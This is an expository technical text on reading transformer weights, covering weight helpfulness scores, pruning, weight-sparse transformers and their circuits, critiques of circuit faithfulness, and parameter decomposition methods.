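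Helpfulness measures whether a weight makes the predictions better. It is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, where the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. For a weight to a logit, the change at one position is

ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if token j comes next,

and only the logarithm if another token comes next.

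In the example above, removing the weight of 1 raises the loss by 0.865 when its token comes next and lowers it by 0.135 otherwise, so the weight helps on average if the token follows more than 13.5% of the time. If the token follows 20% of the time, as the model predicts, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.065 nats on average. If a token never follows, a positive weight to it can only raise the loss, though by very little when the token's predicted probability is tiny.

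Helpfulness measures almost directly whether a weight belongs in an explanation, but it takes a lot of compute to calculate for weights that do not lead directly to a logit. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it can take a lot of text to establish even whether the weight helps or hurts on average.

### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The direct path from the current token and position, the path through attention and the path through the MLP all contribute, but none of them ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because all three paths score it fairly highly and they favour different wrong tokens.

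The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so any effect the weight has on the prediction makes the prediction worse. If training had set each virtual weight separately, there would have been no reason to make this one large. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low.

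When Turner, Wu and Batson sort the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" drops out of the top of the list and "E" rises to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often. The other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capitals.

Both ends of this connection are tokens, so the example does not depend on the quality of a transcoder. That makes it better evidence for interference than the strange connections between features in larger models, which could look strange only because a feature is badly labelled. However, training stopped while the loss was still falling, and further training might have shrunk some of the large useless weights.

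Large weights can also be informative. Another feature in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are among its most helpful. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European", which also makes sense. Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size leads to much the same interpretation.

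A feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words falls between these cases. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain high. Someone who knew only the sizes of the weights could not tell which of these three examples to trust.

### How many weights matter

Across the whole model, a weight's size is a poor predictor of how much it helps. For the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median weight is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is only 1/10,000 of the highest. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight had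 at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The intact model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing every token with equal probability would give 8.32. Removing 85% of the weights loses only about 1.4% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage.

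The remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, while the original model has fewer than three million parameters. When the team kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly.

Better scores would not necessarily solve this problem, because many of the weights seem to be useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Many of the averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but the clearly helpful weights alone made up tens of percent of the sample. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

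Most of the helpful weights help very little. The sample suggests that 2.43% of the weights would be enough to keep 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would be enough to keep 99%. The 2.43% corresponds to about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters, which might be acceptable if each weight were easy to interpret.

That estimate is less certain than the pruning results. It depends on fewer than 200 weights in the sample, and it sums the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing millions together could have a different effect, as self-repair in attention heads shows. Nobody has built the 2.43% model, because finding the right weights would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

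### A better basis

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that removing interference will probably not be enough to make the model readable, and they doubt that any other way of scoring the weights would do much better. They suspect the problem is the choice of tokens and transcoder features as units. The same computation can need many weights in one basis (set of units) and few in another.

Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin a word more likely. In a table of token pairs, this rule takes a million weights, and no filter should remove any of them because they all help. If the basis also contains the units "a word has ended" and "a new word begins", the rule needs only 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the units and 1,000 out of the second. A researcher could recognise the spelling rule in the 2,001 weights but would struggle to see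 it in the million.

These units are also imperfect, because some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things and each of the four attention heads probably does several jobs. Other researchers try to avoid this problem by training models to have few weights, or by splitting a trained model's parameters into simpler components.

### The role of data

Computing effectiveness or helpfulness requires running the model. The team averaged effectiveness over about 537 million tokens and helpfulness over up to a billion. In the formula for weights to logits, w² comes from the wiring, but E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)] depends on the model's activity. Researchers who fitted a model of the worm to recordings used activity to estimate the strengths of the worm's connections. In the transformer, the strengths are known exactly, and the team used activity to find which of them matter.

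Researchers also use data earlier, to train the transcoder. The one-layer model's transcoder learned its features from about 1.6 billion samples of activity. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes reading the concept circuits of image-processing transformers directly from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder, without calculating attributions over a dataset. These weights are the same for every image, but the features they connect come from training on the original model's activity.

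A weight can therefore count as interference on one set of texts and not on another. If an unusual prompt activates two features that never fire together in ordinary text, a large weight between them will affect the answer. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when checking a model's goals, but they are not fully convinced.

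## Making the wiring readable: sparse transformers and parameter decomposition

Turner, Wu and Batson doubted that discarding interference weights would make a transformer readable, because too many useful weights would remain. Researchers have since tried two other approaches. One is to train a new model with so few connections that a person can follow them. The other is to split an existing model's weights into simpler pieces.

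### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over roughly the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept from 100% to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions ("channels") of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

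To measure readability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, individual channels of an attention head, and the points where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. During the search, they fixed nodes outside the circuit at their average activation, and they stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or 86%, for the right token.

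The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly non-zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

In a model of fixed total size, having fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because those weights can go in more places. But the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

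In experiments alongside their fly model, Lappalainen and colleagues also found that sparse wiring made artificial networks more predictable. They were given the connections, whereas training determines the connections in a sparse transformer.

### Closing a quotation mark

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

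1. Six edges lead into and out of two neurons in the first MLP layer. At the token that opens the string, these neurons help to set two channels of the residual stream. One channel is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A seventh edge carries the first channel to the key of an attention head in a later layer. The query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so it needs no edge. The head therefore attends to the opening mark.
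3. An eighth edge carries the second channel to the head's value, so the head copies the type of mark.
4. The ninth edge writes this value to the stream at the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have only 41 edges in the whole model, including these nine. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

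They are less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and attends equally to every position, so it computes their average frequency. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges, and the components the team left out of their simplified account add another 1,217.

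The account predicts mistakes. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. As predicted, the complete model failed to close long nested lists correctly. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained an extra opening bracket. These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because they concern the whole model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

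### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they don't expect to build frontier models this way. They hope instead to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, because its circuits might show researchers what to look for in larger models.

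They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. For part of the training, they ran hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and trained these to match the dense model's predictions.

In one test, the team gave the dense model a double-quoted string. They calculated how the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the string were single-quoted, then translated this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

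The first result shows that the sparse model can be used to find a direction that the dense model uses. It is weaker evidence that the dense model computes that direction through similar connections, because the bridges align activations, not weights.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), by Drori, makes the connections sparse in a substitute for an existing model. It trains transcoder features together with a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off. The input to feature j is

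Σ_i M_ij V_ij z_i,

where z_i is the activation of an earlier feature, V_ij the virtual weight and M_ij either 0 or 1. The mask is the same for every text. It can remove a weight between features that never fire together while keeping an inhibitory one, which a filter based on joint activity would miss.

On Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, many connections made sense, but many features stopped activating during training and the reconstruction error remained high. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 inputs. Most of these seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts, so the method had split one useful feature into many. The method also needs a mask entry for every pair of features. With 12 sets of 4,096 features, that is about 1.1 billion entries for a model with 70 million parameters.

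### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment of Gao and colleagues with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and the advantage was less consistent on the third. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then ran four checks on whether they matched what the model was doing.

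One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore build a circuit for a task the model would not be expected to perform. A model with 10,000 nodes would have more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30, which gives the search many combinations to choose from.

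Another check compared attention patterns. One head attended strongly from the last word to the name in the full model, but equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit worked only because the remaining value channels responded to names and nothing else.

The third check compared individual nodes before and after pruning. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the circuit.

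The last check tested the circuits on sentences where both names had the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. All the sentences used to find the circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was still right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it was not relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those 77 circuits almost always failed on the same-gender sentences, as expected if they used the second rule.

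Normalisation explains some of the misleadingly good scores. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final prediction. Suppose the stream has size 10, with 2 of that pointing towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to size 1 turns that 2 into 0.2. If pruning leaves a stream of size 1 with 0.5 in the right direction, it stays at 0.5 after rescaling. The circuit then scores better than the full model, although it contributes less to the right answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

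Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. In an important change from the original search, Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post, however, had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits. The bracket-counting circuit also passed a check much like Drori's last one by predicting the complete model's mistakes on new inputs. The critique therefore does not refute the original circuits, but it shows that small size and low loss are not enough to establish a circuit.

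Another reply, from a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, suggested a stricter test, in which an optimiser looks for the combination of discarded nodes that does the most damage when put back, and a faithful circuit should still work. Removing all the discarded nodes at once is a weaker test because the search for a circuit can discard nodes whose removal has effects that cancel out. The latest method for decomposing the weights of existing models includes the stricter test.

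### Splitting a trained model's weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the model as it is and looks for components that add up to its weights:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, and each component is a list of the same length. Only a few components should matter on any one input, and each should be simple. Researchers can treat components that meet these conditions as candidates for the model's separate mechanisms.

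The singular value decomposition, which Merullo and colleagues applied to attention heads, also splits a matrix into simple parts. But it produces no more parts than the matrix has dimensions, so it would find at most two in the earlier example of a model that passes three features through a two-dimensional stream. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out this limitation and notes that the method works on one layer at a time, although a mechanism may span several.

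That paper introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which was too computationally demanding for all but very small networks and sensitive to its settings. Each component took up as much memory as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method less computationally demanding and more robust. It builds components from "subcomponents", each of which reads one direction and writes another within a single weight matrix. The method tests which subcomponents matter on an input by removing random combinations of the others, wholly or partly, and checking that the output stays the same.

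The team tested both methods on toy networks, and the newer method recovered the networks' mechanisms better. Parameter decomposition has worked on toy networks in superposition and on mechanisms that do not line up with individual neurons or layers. The mechanisms in these tests were already known, as the microprocessor's were, but a language model may not divide into separate mechanisms as neatly.

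### The five losses

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, u_c is the direction it writes and Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. A second neural network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m_c, which can take any value from g_c to 1. An important subcomponent (g_c = 1) must stay, while an unimportant one (g_c = 0) can be present, absent or anything in between.

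Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes under masks that an optimiser chose to do the most damage |
| Importance | Having many important subcomponents at one token |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important at many tokens |
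| Remainder | A large Δ |

The reconstruction losses must cover many combinations of masks because effects can cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the parts labelled unimportant at once could miss them. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

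The frequency loss discourages the method from merging unrelated jobs into one subcomponent. With importances of 0 or 1, a subcomponent that matters at n tokens adds n × log₂(1 + n) to this loss. If two jobs each matter at 7 tokens, with no overlap, two separate subcomponents add 2 × 7 × log₂ 8 = 42, while a single one that does both jobs adds 14 × log₂ 15, or about 55. The importance loss would be 14 either way.

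### A small language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every weight matrix except the embedding and unembedding in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each token. Many of the subcomponents responded to recognisable things, such as coordinating conjunctions or opening brackets. Allowing more subcomponents did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders kept splitting features as the transcoders were made larger.

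The subcomponents spanned attention heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent directed attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing the other query subcomponents changed it little. A researcher who studied each head separately would have to find the same mechanism several times.

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction, with and without the adversarial test:

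| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two readable paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing the last subcomponent of the first path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his", so the full model uses this path. The six do not fully explain the prediction, because they do not suppress the competing predictions that other parts of the model can produce. Even the 150 fall short of the model's own probability under the adversarial test, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150.

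The prompt "< u , v", which has an unclosed angle bracket, shows how misleading complete removal can be. Removing certain attention subcomponents from the full model cut the probability of a closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. But removing them from a circuit of 158 subcomponents, with everything outside the circuit already removed, left it near 1.

We can't tell from the sizes of these circuits whether the sparse model's 12-node quotation circuit is a better explanation, because the models, tasks and units differ, and Gao and colleagues did not test their circuit adversarially.

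The decomposition is also far from perfect. With all its subcomponents present, it predicts text almost as well as the model, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. With only those of non-zero importance, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 after 320. Some of this weakness may be harmless, because an optimiser can combine interference from many unused parts in a way that would never occur otherwise. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

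As a practical test, researchers edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

### Why the weights are not enough

Parameter decomposition takes weights apart, but it has to run the model to decide how. The simplest matrix shows why. The two-dimensional identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, can be split in at least two ways:

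[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = ½[1 1; 1 1] + ½[1 −1; −1 1]

Both splits are exact, and all four parts are equally simple. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one of its parts for each input, while the second needs both. If the inputs are (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs only one part and the first needs both. The weights are the same in each case, so we can tell which split corresponds to separate jobs only by looking at the inputs.

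Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure of how strongly a query subcomponent interacts with a key subcomponent "static", but even this measure uses activity. A subcomponent's direction does not show whether its activations are usually positive or negative, so they take the sign from data.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, rely more on activity. They learn features of the model's activations and pieces of a weight matrix together, pairing each piece with a feature so that the piece is switched on only when the feature is active. They train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the model's final prediction, which gives a more direct training signal in a deep model.

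### Scale in late 2026

A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still puts the limit for readable sparse transformers at tens of millions of non-zero parameters and says that training them takes much more compute than usual. Researchers have made more progress in reading the existing sparse models than in scaling them up. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

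The language model that has been decomposed in full has 67 million parameters. Cao and colleagues worked with much larger models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have about two and eight billion parameters, but decomposed only one matrix in each. They gave a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

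Cao and colleagues, who developed the competing method, ran this comparison and applied the older method to a single matrix instead of a whole model. They also dropped two of the older method's requirements, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unimportant ones can be removed in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to label, but without those requirements it is less certain that they are the parts the model uses.
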